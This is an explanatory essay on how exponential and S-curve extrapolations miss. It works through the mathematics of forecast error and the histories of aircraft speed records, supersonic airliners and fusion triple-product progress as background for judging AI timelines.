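# Technology forecasts that extended exponential trends too far, and what their record implies for AI timelines

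## How an exponential forecast is made and how it can miss

Trend extrapolation means measuring how fast a quantity has grown and assuming it will keep growing at the same pace. Engineers, companies and governments have used it to forecast the speed of aircraft, the clock rates of processors, the demand for electricity and the spread of solar panels. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) also rest on it. Some trends stopped soon after forecasters had extended them by decades, while others continued long after experts expected them to flatten. Using that record to judge AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, requires a little arithmetic and some care about what each forecaster claimed.

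### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage in each period, which means it also takes a constant time to double. A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every two years reaches 200 after two years, 400 after four, 3,200 after ten and 102,400 after twenty. Its growth rate stays at about 41% a year, but the amount added each year rises from about 41 units in the first year to about 30,000 in the twentieth.

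Moore's law is the best-known exponential forecast. Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) treats this as one instance of a wider pattern in which the costs of many technologies fall exponentially, each at its own rate.

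On an ordinary chart, an exponential trend looks flat for a long time and then almost vertical. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 51,200 to 102,400, so the trend becomes a straight line. Forecasters then extend that line. Farmer and Lafond use the simplest form of this method. They take the logarithm of the latest figure and add its average past yearly change once for every year ahead.

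Such a forecast can miss even if the trend never stops. The forecaster may have the growth rate slightly wrong. If the quantity in the example grows at 35% a year instead of 41%, it reaches about 40,400 after twenty years, well under half of the forecast. Random shocks also accumulate, because each year's growth starts from wherever the previous year ended. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the expected squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the growth rate. The τ term comes from the shocks and the τ²/m term from the misjudged growth rate. The two are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. If someone extends ten years of data by thirty years, most of the expected squared error comes from misjudging the growth rate.

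### The logistic curve and its ceiling

Few quantities can double forever. The textbook chapter *Growth Models* lists physical, technological, economic and social limits as the usual obstacles. The standard way to put a limit into the mathematics is the logistic equation, which the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst developed in 1838 to describe population growth:

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the quantity, y' is the amount it grows per unit of time, and L is the ceiling at which growth stops. The constant k is the growth rate while y is still tiny compared with L, and the bracket is the share of the ceiling still unused. The growth rate is 99% of k at one hundredth of the ceiling, half of k at half the ceiling, and almost zero close to the ceiling. The result is an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first, then slows and levels off.

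"Slowing down" can mean different things on such a curve. The percentage growth rate falls from the start, but the amount added each year rises until the quantity reaches half of L, the inflection point, and then falls. The level itself never falls. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns that levels, logarithms and growth rates therefore imply different notions of speed. One analyst can correctly report record additions while another correctly reports a declining growth rate from the same data.

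The early part of the curve gives very little warning of what follows. The equation has the solution y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the date of the inflection point. Long before t₀ this is almost the same as the pure exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the exponential by the logistic curve gives a simple expression for how far apart they are:

continued exponential ÷ logistic curve = 1/(1 − y/L)

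When the quantity reaches a twentieth of its ceiling, the exponential is 5% too high. The error grows to 11% at a tenth of the ceiling and 100% at half. The table uses the earlier example of a quantity that starts at about 100 and doubles every two years, and adds a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Continued exponential | Logistic curve | Share of ceiling reached | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 1% | 1.01 |
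| 4 | 400 | 385 | 4% | 1.04 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1,379 | 14% | 1.16 |
| 12 | 6,400 | 3,902 | 39% | 1.64 |
| 16 | 25,600 | 7,191 | 72% | 3.56 |
| 20 | 102,400 | 9,110 | 91% | 11.24 |

For eight years the two columns are close enough that ordinary scatter in the data could hide the difference, but twelve years later they differ by a factor of eleven. Real data are often noisy enough to hide the early gap. In the transistor costs that Farmer and Lafond collected, the yearly changes varied around their average with a standard deviation of 0.24 in natural logarithms. A gap of 11% is about 0.105 on the same scale, less than half of one typical year's noise. The gap takes a little over three doubling times to grow from 11% to 100%, or just over six years in the example.

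A forecaster cannot calculate the gap in advance, because the formula requires the ceiling, L, and early data fit a low ceiling with fast growth about as well as a high ceiling with slow growth.

The percentages above assume a symmetric logistic curve. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) compiled 120 historical growth trajectories and found that a related asymmetric curve, with its inflection point before the halfway mark, forecast them better. Growth slows sooner on that curve, so the same calculation puts the exponential about 24% too high at one twentieth of the ceiling and more than four times too high at half. A careful observer would have a better chance of noticing the slowdown, but only if they already knew the original growth rate precisely.

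### Stacked S-curves

A long exponential trend can also consist of several S-curves in a row. *Innovation Trajectories within the Support of Decisions* (2012) describes a pattern in which a technology improves until it matures and nears its natural limit, and then a different technology begins its own S-curve. If each new technology has a ceiling eight times as high as the last, and a new one takes over every six years, the overall trend doubles every two years on average, even though each technology levels off. Forecasters call the outer line that touches the successive curves an "envelope", as in MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves*. An expert who knows the current technology well may see its ceiling correctly but wrongly conclude that the whole trend is about to end. An outsider who sees only the long-run trend may make the opposite mistake and count on a successor that nobody has invented,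 or that works but costs too much.

### Two ways to measure a miss

A forecast overshoots if progress is smaller or comes later than predicted, and undershoots if progress is larger or comes sooner. Because a fall in price counts as progress, a price forecast overshoots when buyers end up paying more than predicted.

The size of a miss depends on how one measures it. The level error is the ratio of the forecast to the actual value on a given date. In the table, a forecast of 102,400 for year 20 was too high by a factor of about 11. If the exponential had continued and the forecaster had predicted the logistic value of 9,110, the forecast would have been too low by the same factor. In percentages, however, the overshoot is more than 1,000% and the undershoot is only 91%. Farmer and Lafond instead define the error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the actual value,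 which makes a forecast of twice the true value and a forecast of half of it equally bad.

The date error is the number of years between when a forecaster expected a quantity to reach some level and when it did. In the example, the exponential reaches 5,000 after 11.3 years and the logistic curve after 13.3, so the forecast is two years early. For a level of 9,000, the dates are 13.0 and 19.6 years, and the forecast is more than six years early. For a level of 12,000, the date error is undefined, because the logistic curve never gets that high. Any average of date errors leaves out such cases, which include some of the worst overshoots.

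A forecast about a fast-moving technology can be badly wrong about the level in a particular year and still be nearly right about when the technology will reach a given level. As long as the trend continues, a forecast that is off by a factor of two in level is off by one doubling time in date. That is two years for a quantity that doubles every two years and a decade for one that doubles every ten.

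### Four claims that sound alike

People often call four kinds of claim "forecasts": a trend in a measured quantity, the date of an invention, the size of a market, and a target in a plan. These claims fail for different reasons, and a trend line directly supports only the first.

Forecasts of a measured quantity are the easiest to check. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. That is a hundredfold rise in thirty years, or a doubling every four and a half years.

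The date of an invention is harder to determine. Muehlhauser also quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks what accuracy would count as reliable. To forecast an invention from a trend, a forecaster must first decide what level of the measured quantity the invention requires. That judgement can be wrong even if the trend continues exactly as predicted.

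A market forecast also depends on buyers, prices and competitors, so a machine can meet its specifications on schedule and still sell badly. Market claims are also easy to garble because, as Tankwa stresses, total stocks, yearly additions and market shares are different quantities. According to the figures Wagenvoort uses, electric vehicles made up about 20% of new car sales in 2024 but only about 5% of the cars on the road. A prediction that electric cars "will reach 25%" could refer to either share, and the two would reach that level years apart.

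OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook, distinguishes a forecast, which is the most accurate prediction possible, from a goal, which is what one would like to happen. The International Energy Agency's figure of 65% for electric vehicles' share of new car sales in 2030 is a target, because it belongs to a scenario for reaching net-zero emissions. If sales fall short, the agency has not necessarily made a bad prediction.

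Forecasts and plans can be hard to separate in practice. The 1967 forecast of European power capacity started from a "programmed" figure for 1970, so it was partly an extrapolation from a plan. According to *Growth Models*, the semiconductor industry used Moore's law as a roadmap for the timing of future capabilities. When companies coordinate their investment around a trend, they help keep it going, so its continuation is weaker evidence that trends continue without such coordination.

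Forecasters also build these claims on one another. They use a measured trend to predict a machine by a certain year, then use the machine to predict a market, and a government or company bases a plan on that market. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones hold, so the success or failure of the whole sequence is weak evidence about the original trend.

Muehlhauser notes that writers who consider long-range forecasting feasible tend to list a few famous successes, while those who consider it hopeless list a few famous failures. Supersonic airliners, fusion power, processor clock rates, electricity demand and solar power all attract attention because they are famous or well documented. They can show how forecasts go wrong, but counting the overshoots and undershoots among them doesn't show how often either error occurs.

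Even a systematic collection can be biased. Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by availability and kept only technologies with a statistically significant fall in cost. This excluded 13 of 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Estimating how often each error occurs requires collections in which researchers score both hits and misses, such as the one Fye and colleagues (2013) examined in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*.

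## Aircraft speed and supersonic airliners

Aircraft speed is a common example of an exponential trend that stopped. Pilots repeatedly broke speed records during the first sixty years of powered flight, and by the 1950s some forecasters had extended the curve to spaceflight and beyond. The official record for crewed jet aircraft has stood since 1976. Supersonic airliners are a separate case. Engineers built a model that flew at twice the speed of sound in regular service, but airlines bought very few.

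### The speed records

The Wright brothers' first flight, in December 1903, had a ground speed of about 11 km/h into a headwind. Official records began in November 1906, when Alberto Santos-Dumont flew at 41 km/h in Paris. The table lists selected official records since then, and its last column gives the average doubling time since the previous record listed.

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) | Doubling time (years) |
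|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 41 | – |
| Sept 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 204 | 3 |
| Nov 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston | 429 | 9 |
| Oct 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston | 709 | 15 |
| Apr 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 | 50 |
| Nov 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 | 18 |
| Aug 1955 | North American F-100C | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,323 | 22 |
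| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet with bypass and afterburner | 3,332 | 7 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet with bypass and afterburner | 3,530 | 135 |

From 1913 to 1965 the speed record doubled every 12.8 years on average. A forecaster who extended that rate from 1965 would have expected aeroplanes to reach orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, around 2004, and to pass 90,000 km/h by late 2026. That is more than 25 times the actual record.

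Progress varied widely around the average. Between 1934 and 1939 the record rose by only 6%, because propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Jets and rockets then brought much higher speeds. A German rocket aircraft secretly passed 1,000 km/h in 1941, and a British jet set the first official postwar record. Between 1965 and 1976 the record again rose by 6%, but this time no faster successor followed. A forecaster could not have told from the speed records alone which pause would end.

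The speed data also showed no sign that growth was about to stop. On a logistic curve, growth would have slowed first, but aircraft speed rose by a factor of two and a half in the decade before May 1965, its fastest growth since the 1910s.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the aircraft speed series as stacked S-curves from three or four generations of technology. It calls the last generation ramjets, which have no rotating compressor and use the vehicle's own speed to compress air. Strictly speaking, the SR-71 had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed, because some of the air bypassed the engine core and went straight into the afterburner.

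Rocket aircraft flew faster, though only for minutes at a time. In October 1947 Chuck Yeager took the Bell X-1 past Mach 1, the speed of sound, which is about 1,225 km/h at sea level and 1,060 km/h at airliners' cruising altitude. The Bell X-2 passed Mach 3 in September 1956, on a flight that killed its pilot, Mel Apt, and in October 1967 William Knight reached Mach 6.7, or 7,274 km/h, in the X-15 (Hallion 2010, *Hypersonic Power Projection*). Spacecraft went faster still, with Yuri Gagarin reaching orbital speed in April 1961 and Apollo crews later returning from the Moon at almost 40,000 km/h.

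Forecasters who put aircraft and space capsules on one graph got a far steeper curve than the table shows. They also changed what they were measuring, because a jet takes off from a runway, cruises for an hour and lands, while a capsule coasts through a vacuum after a few minutes of thrust.

### Heinlein's curve and Stine's

In February 1952, the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein published "Where To?" in the magazine *Galaxy*, using the changes between 1900 and 1952 to predict the year 2000. According to Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!*, Heinlein argued that human achievement, including transport, would rise ever more steeply, and illustrated this with a graph that had no numbers.

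The curve has no unit, so nobody can calculate how far off it was, but Heinlein's specific predictions are easier to judge. His transport predictions did worst. He expected people to live on the Moon and travel through the solar system by 2000, and he also expected personal flying vehicles. These predictions all overshot. But he correctly predicted a personal telephone small enough for a handbag and correctly ruled out faster-than-light travel.

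*We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018), a post on the blog Observational Epidemiology, argues that 1900 came at the end of a huge burst of invention, so starting the graph twenty years earlier would have changed its shape. It also suggests that several steep S-curves coincided by chance after the Second World War, so people naturally believed that progress was exponential.

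G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer who also wrote science fiction, used actual speeds in the essay "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" (May 1961). In the excerpt reprinted as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the series starts with a person walking at 4 miles per hour in 30,000 BC and a horse at 30 in 2000 BC. Ships reach 40 miles per hour by 1800 and trains 128 by 1905. Aeroplanes start at 30 in 1903 and reach Mach 2 in 1952 (Stine's date is a year too early), and then rockets take over.

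Stine then tried to straighten the curve, which looked exponential on an ordinary scale. It still bent upward when speed was plotted on a logarithmic scale, so growth was faster than exponential. Stine next plotted time on a reversed logarithmic scale, which stretches out the years just before a chosen end date, and reported that the curve still bent upward. Stine concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and worried that this forecast might be too cautious.

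The mathematics explains how a curve can reach infinity on a particular date. An exponential never does, because each doubling takes as long as the last. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, however, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The simplest curve of this kind is

v = C/(1982 − t)

where v is speed, t is the year and C is a constant. Speed doubles whenever the time left until 1982 halves. It doubles between 1902 and 1942, again by 1962, again by 1972 and again by 1977. Fitting such a curve to data always produces a date at which the quantity becomes infinite, whether or not anything in the world could make that happen.

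Stine recognized that the speed of each kind of vehicle had risen sharply and then levelled off, and that each further jump had come from a device based on a new idea. Stine did not know what would come after rockets, but reasoned that since the curve kept rising, "a true scientific breakthrough of major importance" had to be coming within twenty years. This reverses cause and effect, because the long trend rose as a result of people inventing successors and so could not by itself guarantee the next one.

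Broderick (1997) raised two objections to the curve in *STINE*, an extract, posted to a mailing list, from a book on accelerating technology. First, the curve joined several unrelated histories. Second, nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, and even getting close takes an enormous amount of energy. Broderick estimated that a 100-ton starship at 99.99% of the speed of light would have a kinetic energy of more than 220 million megatons of TNT. The standard formula gives about 150 million, but the lower figure doesn't weaken the objection.

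Stine answered the energy problem by extrapolating another trend, in controllable energy, which implied that by 1981 one person would command as much energy as the Sun generates. He thought all such trends, including life expectancy, would go vertical before 2000, so that people born after that year would live forever unless they had an accident. The agreement among the curves added very little support to his forecasts, because he had extended them all by the same method.

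Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, reviewed the essay's claims and credited Stine only with anticipating the exponential growth of computing power. When Broderick asked about the old predictions in the 1990s, Stine would not back down and replied that science fiction was "STILL too conservative" (Broderick, 1996).

### The Air Force curve and Sputnik

Stine had some reason for confidence. According to the essay, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the speed curve in 1953 to persuade people that spaceflight was coming. Stine wrote that officers used it that year to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It travelled at 18,000 miles per hour, according to Air Force Magazine (2007). A Soviet probe reached escape velocity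 in January 1959.

If the story is true, the forecast is one of the most accurate extrapolations on record. The evidence is weak, though, because it rests on Stine's account, published eight years after the supposed forecast and more than three years after Sputnik. Stine may have had good information, since he worked closely with William O. Davis, a former chief of the same Air Force office. But without a dated graph from 1953, there is no way to tell whether the officers named late 1957 in advance, gave a range of dates that happened to include it, or remembered their forecast as more exact than it was.

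Stine's own figures are another reason for caution. By his account, aircraft took about fourteen years to go from 500 miles per hour to Mach 2, or roughly 1,300 miles per hour. Speed then had to rise almost fourteenfold in five years to reach 18,000 miles per hour by late 1957. A curve fitted only to aircraft speeds would not come close to predicting that. The officers must have included rockets (the German V-2 had already reached about 3,500 miles per hour in the 1940s) or assumed that growth would accelerate sharply.

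People could also tell that satellites were possible without a speed curve. In May 1946 a Douglas Aircraft Company team that later became the RAND Corporation reported to the Army Air Forces that engineers could already design and build one, as Hallion recounts. In March 1948 a group of scientists advising the US military agreed that a satellite was feasible, but advised against building one because neither the Navy nor the Air Force had shown that it would be worth the cost. In October 1954 the organisers of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme planned for 1957 and 1958, called on governments to launch satellites. This call came after the Air Force curve and did much to determine when the first satellite was launched.

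Most people at the time expected too little. NASA's *Vanguard*, a history of an early American satellite project, recalls that laymen tended to ridicule the idea of a satellite in the decade before Sputnik. Experts remained cautious even after the launch. The editor's introduction to Stine's excerpt collects several of their forecasts:

| Forecast | First person in space or orbit | First crewed trip to the Moon |
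|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, soon after Sputnik | 1968 | About 2000 |
| *Look* magazine's pooled experts, start of 1958 | 1970–1980 | 1990s |
| Stine, soon after Sputnik | 1967 | – |
| *Look* magazine's pooled experts, January 1960 | End of 1961 | 1967–1969 |
| What happened | April 1961 | December 1968 |

The first three forecasts gave dates at least six years too late, and the two early dates for the Moon were two or three decades too late. Two years later the pooled experts got both dates almost exactly right. Stine's essay of 1961 therefore came at the end of a run of forecasts that had been too slow, including his own. He concluded that forecasters should trust the steepest curve available, but this approach failed almost at once. Crewed vehicles reached orbital speed in the year he expected and nearly reached escape velocity by the end of the decade, but then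 stopped getting much faster.

### Clauser's complaint

Francis Clauser, an aeronautical engineer, drew a similar lesson in a report for the National Academy of Sciences (Clauser, 1967). He observed that people who compared old forecasts of aircraft, engines and radars with what happened later "invariably" found that engineers had been too conservative. The engineers' current problems looked so hard that they imagined "a natural barrier ahead" and drew a curve that flattened.

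In 1967, the jet speed record was two years old and would rise by only another 6%. The X-15 set its own record that October, and no piloted aeroplane has flown faster since, except spacecraft returning from orbit. Platt (1965) judged that travel speed had peaked, which was closer to the truth.

Clauser may have been right about the history. Engineers had predicted problems with propellers and at the speed of sound, and aircraft had overcome both. His remark also covered radar, engine power and aircraft size, which kept improving. His mistake was to treat a common bias among forecasters as evidence about a particular barrier. Engineers may usually worry too early, but that doesn't show whether an aircraft that runs hotter and burns more fuel is worth building. Forecasters remained interested in maximum speed after the record stopped rising, and *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy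 and Staib, 1984) compared eight models for it.

### Why aeroplanes stopped getting faster

Several drawbacks grow with speed, and together they made each increase beyond 3,530 km/h harder to justify. No single law of physics limited aircraft to that speed, as the X-15 had flown twice as fast.

**Drag.** Air resistance follows the formula

drag = ½ρv²CA

where ρ is the density of the air, v is speed, A is the reference area of the aircraft and C is a coefficient that depends on its shape and Mach number. At the same height and with the same coefficient, twice the speed means four times the drag. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so it rises eightfold. Near Mach 1 the coefficient itself jumps, because shock waves form around the aircraft. Pilots can reduce drag by climbing into thinner air, but wings and jet engines need air too.

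**Fuel.** For a jet in steady cruise, engineers estimate range with the Breguet equation:

range = (v/c) × (L/D) × ln(W₁/W₂)

Here c is the weight of fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights before and after it burns its fuel. Higher speed increases range if L/D and c stay the same, but both get worse in supersonic flight. A large subsonic airliner has an L/D of roughly 17, while Concorde's was about 7. Concorde flew more than twice as fast, which roughly made up for its lower L/D. But its engines burned nearly twice as much fuel per unit of thrust, so it flew only about half as far on the same fraction of its weight in fuel.

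**Heat.** Air that a fast aircraft brings to a halt against its nose becomes hot. The temperature it reaches is approximately

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number. At cruising height T is about 217 K, or −56 °C. The formula gives about 117 °C at Mach 2, 390 °C at Mach 3.2 and more than 1,000 °C at Mach 5. Ordinary aluminium alloys weaken if they spend thousands of hours much above 120 °C. Concorde's designers therefore stopped near Mach 2, and the SR-71's designers used titanium. Even at Concorde's speed passengers could feel the effect. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde* (2026) quotes a curator from the National Air and Space Museum who noticed on its last flight that the windows were warm.

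The same heat affects the engine. A turbojet has to slow the incoming air before compressing it, which heats the air before any fuel burns. The turbine can withstand only a certain temperature, so the faster the aircraft flies, the less heat the fuel can safely add. A ramjet has no turbine but still slows the air. A scramjet lets the air stay supersonic while the fuel burns. Hallion notes that engineers had proposed scramjets half a century before one first powered a hypersonic vehicle, the uncrewed X-43, in 2004. It reached almost 10,900 km/h, but its engine ran for only about ten seconds.

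Hallion describes how hypersonic programmes, which aim for Mach 5 and above, repeatedly started with great promises and lost support once engineers produced realistic estimates of performance, schedule and cost. In a preface to his study, Rebecca Grant adds that such aircraft had been "just 10 to 20 years away" for a very long time.

Even with unlimited money and perfect materials, travel between places on Earth has a natural speed limit of about 28,000 km/h. At that speed, just above the atmosphere, the ground curves away as fast as a vehicle falls towards it, so the vehicle stays in orbit and needs no wings. A passenger could reach the far side of the planet, 20,000 km away, in about 43 minutes. At any higher speed, the vehicle would climb away from Earth unless it pushed itself back down.

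The benefit of extra speed shrinks long before that. A flight of 5,600 km, roughly the distance from New York to London, takes 6.2 hours at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves 3.1 hours, and doubling it again saves only another 1.6. The time passengers spend in airports stays the same. Some of the demand for faster jets also disappeared because spy satellites, launched by the rockets on Stine's graph, took over much of the work for which the US Air Force had wanted very fast aircraft.

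In *Nothing Lasts Forever*, Reed blames sonic booms, fuel consumption and the heating of materials for the end of the speed race, and notes that aviation then progressed in other ways. Airliners carried more people farther, used less fuel and became safer. A forecaster who tracked the cost of a seat would have seen continued improvement.

### Supersonic airliners

Ordinary travellers' speeds had always risen more slowly than record speeds. Hallion sums up American travel as 6, 60 and 600 miles per hour at the start of the nineteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, a doubling about every thirty years. When jet airliners entered wide service at the end of the 1950s, many people in the industry expected supersonic airliners to follow within a decade or two.

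Romberg, of the Boeing Airplane Company (the firm's name until 1961), wrote in a paper that supersonic transports would "likely handle the bulk of future long-haul traffic". The paper listed economics and sonic boom among the main problems, so the industry knew of these risks early on.

Britain and France developed Concorde together, and the Soviet Union built the Tupolev Tu-144, which carried passengers only briefly. The US government backed a larger, faster design by Boeing. People often say that US officials in the 1960s expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic aircraft by 1990, but that figure is unconfirmed and should not carry much weight. Britain and France built 20 Concordes, including prototypes, and only 14 entered airline service. If the figure of 500 is right, the forecast was too high by a factor of 25 or more.

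The technical forecast was much more accurate. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, as National Geographic recounts. It cruised at Mach 2 and halved the travel time between New York and London. In terms of the four kinds of claim, the trend in speed held long enough for engineers to build the aircraft, but the forecast of commercial success was wrong.

Sonic boom was part of the reason. An aircraft moving faster than sound outruns its own pressure waves, which pile up into a shock wave that trails behind it in a cone. People on the ground hear a bang when the cone's edge passes over them. The bang is heard along the whole supersonic part of the route, so a flight across a continent can disturb people for thousands of kilometres. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight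 Over Land*, reports that the agency acted on surveys that showed public concern about noise. The ban left supersonic airliners with ocean routes and took away most of the American domestic market.

The price of crude oil also roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. This hurt every airline, but it was worst for Concorde, which burned so much fuel per passenger. Airlines could spread the cost of a Boeing 747 flight over several hundred seats, whereas Concorde had about 100.

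Congress stopped funding the American project in 1971, before the overland ban and the oil shock, so neither can explain its end. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, still before the ban and months before oil prices jumped. By then, the likely costs and the likely opposition to noise had already put off legislators and airlines, and later events worsened a bad market.

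People kept predicting even faster airliners after the cancellation. In the early 1970s the American industry's Aerospace magazine described a possible hydrogen-fuelled transport that would fly at three times Concorde's speed, followed in the much more distant future by rocket-powered suborbital airliners. Broderick cites the futurist FM-2030, who predicted in 1973 that aircraft in the late 1980s would be able to reach any place on Earth in under forty minutes. Airliners in 2026 cruise at about the same speed as those of 1960.

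### Supersonic projects in late 2026

The legal obstacle may soon shrink. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to lift the overland ban. The order gives the agency until mid-2027 to finalise noise standards for supersonic aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit, as Maharishi reported. Aircraft could then fly faster than sound over land if they were quiet enough. NASA has been testing the X-59 to show that this is possible. The aircraft's shape is supposed to reduce the boom to a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*).

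The American company Boom Supersonic wants to build a new supersonic airliner, Overture. Its small demonstrator, the XB-1, has flown faster than sound several times. According to InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026), Overture is supposed to carry 60 to 80 passengers at about 1,800 km/h without afterburners. That would make it slower than the last supersonic airliner, Concorde, which flew at about 2,150 km/h.

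Boom's engine is still at an early stage. On 21 November 2026, Boom ran a prototype of the engine's core for the first time, near Denver. InternetUA reports that the core started on the second attempt, ran briefly and reached 6,500 revolutions per minute, and that Boom plans to extend the tests over the following two months. A core contains the compressor, combustor and turbine but is not a complete aircraft engine. Boom also intends to use the core in a 42-megawatt gas turbine for sale to data centres, which it expects to bring to market first.

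Boom's 2029 target for Overture is in doubt. Scott Kirby, chief executive of United Airlines, one of Overture's first customers, said in an interview released in October 2026, "It's not going to happen in '29." EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) notes that Kirby did not specify whether he meant the first flight, certification or passenger service.

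## Fusion power

Fusion power would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the Sun. Scientists and governments have forecast working power plants since the 1950s, but as of late 2026 no fusion plant supplied electricity to a grid. During part of that time, the main measure of progress in fusion experiments grew faster than the number of transistors on a chip.

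### What a fusion plant needs

Most designs burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei join to make a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse readily only at tens of millions of degrees or more. At those temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. Physicists usually give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C.

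In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions that a useful reactor would have to meet. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, go through the derivation. The helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy from each reaction and can heat the surrounding plasma, while the neutron escapes with the rest. The plasma keeps itself hot if the helium supplies heat at least as fast as heat leaks out. Leaving out losses through radiation, this means

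(n²/4) × R × E ≥ 3nT/τ

where n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature, R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. The confinement time, τ, is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes. Rearranging the formula and multiplying both sides by T gives

nTτ ≥ 12T²/(R × E)

Between about 10 and 20 keV, R rises roughly in proportion to T², so the right-hand side hardly changes. Physicists can therefore track progress with one number, the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. The formula gives a minimum of about 3,000 in units of 10¹⁸ keV·s/m³, the units used for all triple products below. Real plasmas need a higher triple product because they also radiate energy and are cooler at the edge. *Too cheap to meter* (2026), a study of fusion costs, uses a threshold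 of 6,000.

Energy gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. A gain of 1 is called scientific breakeven, but a power plant needs much more. If a laser turns 10% of its electricity into light and a turbine turns 40% of the heat back into electricity, the plant needs a gain of 25 just to run its laser. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical plants need a gain of at least about 20 if magnets hold the plasma and about 100 if lasers compress it.

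### The triple product from 1969 to 1995

In the late 1960s Soviet physicists announced much better confinement in a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the plasma. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes an "international stampede" to build more tokamaks. The table gives selected tokamak records from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), which compiles data from published experiments.

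| Year | Tokamak | Triple product | Doubling time since previous row (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 0.02 | – |
| 1972 | ST (US) | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| 1976 | PLT (US) | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 1978 | Alcator A (US) | 24 | 0.7 |
| 1984 | Alcator C (US) | 120 | 2.6 |
| 1991 | JET (Europe) | 610 | 3 |
| 1995 | TFTR (US) | 790 | 9 |

The record rose almost 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling every 1.7 years on average. Physicists liked to compare this with Moore's law. A slide in *ITER for DESY* (Lister, 2007) gave doubling times of 1.8 years for fusion and 2 years for transistors. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (Shiltsev, 2011) fitted exponentials to both series, and its fits work out to doubling times of 1.7 years for fusion and 1.9 for transistors. The rate depends on the starting point, however. ITER's *On the road to Geneva ... once more* also compares fusion with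 Moore's law, but describes a 100,000-fold improvement at about a factor of ten per decade, or a doubling about every three years.

The average also hides a marked slowdown in growth. The triple product doubled about every 11 months until 1978, then every 3.4 years until 1995. Aircraft speed showed no similar slowdown before it stopped rising. When Lister showed the slide, the tokamak record was already twelve years old.

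### The forecast dates

The best-known early forecast predates all of these data. In August 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported that he predicted people would be generating electricity from fusion by 1975 and insisted that this was conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project.

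Bhabha's forecast was an expert's guess about an invention, encouraged by how quickly fission reactors had followed the atomic bomb. He had no trend to extend, since fusion research was still largely secret and Lawson's analysis remained classified until 1957. Amasa Bishop, who directed the early American programme, was just as hopeful. ITER's *When fusion was almost there* quotes his view that a full-scale device might come "within the next decade or two", given hard work and some luck.

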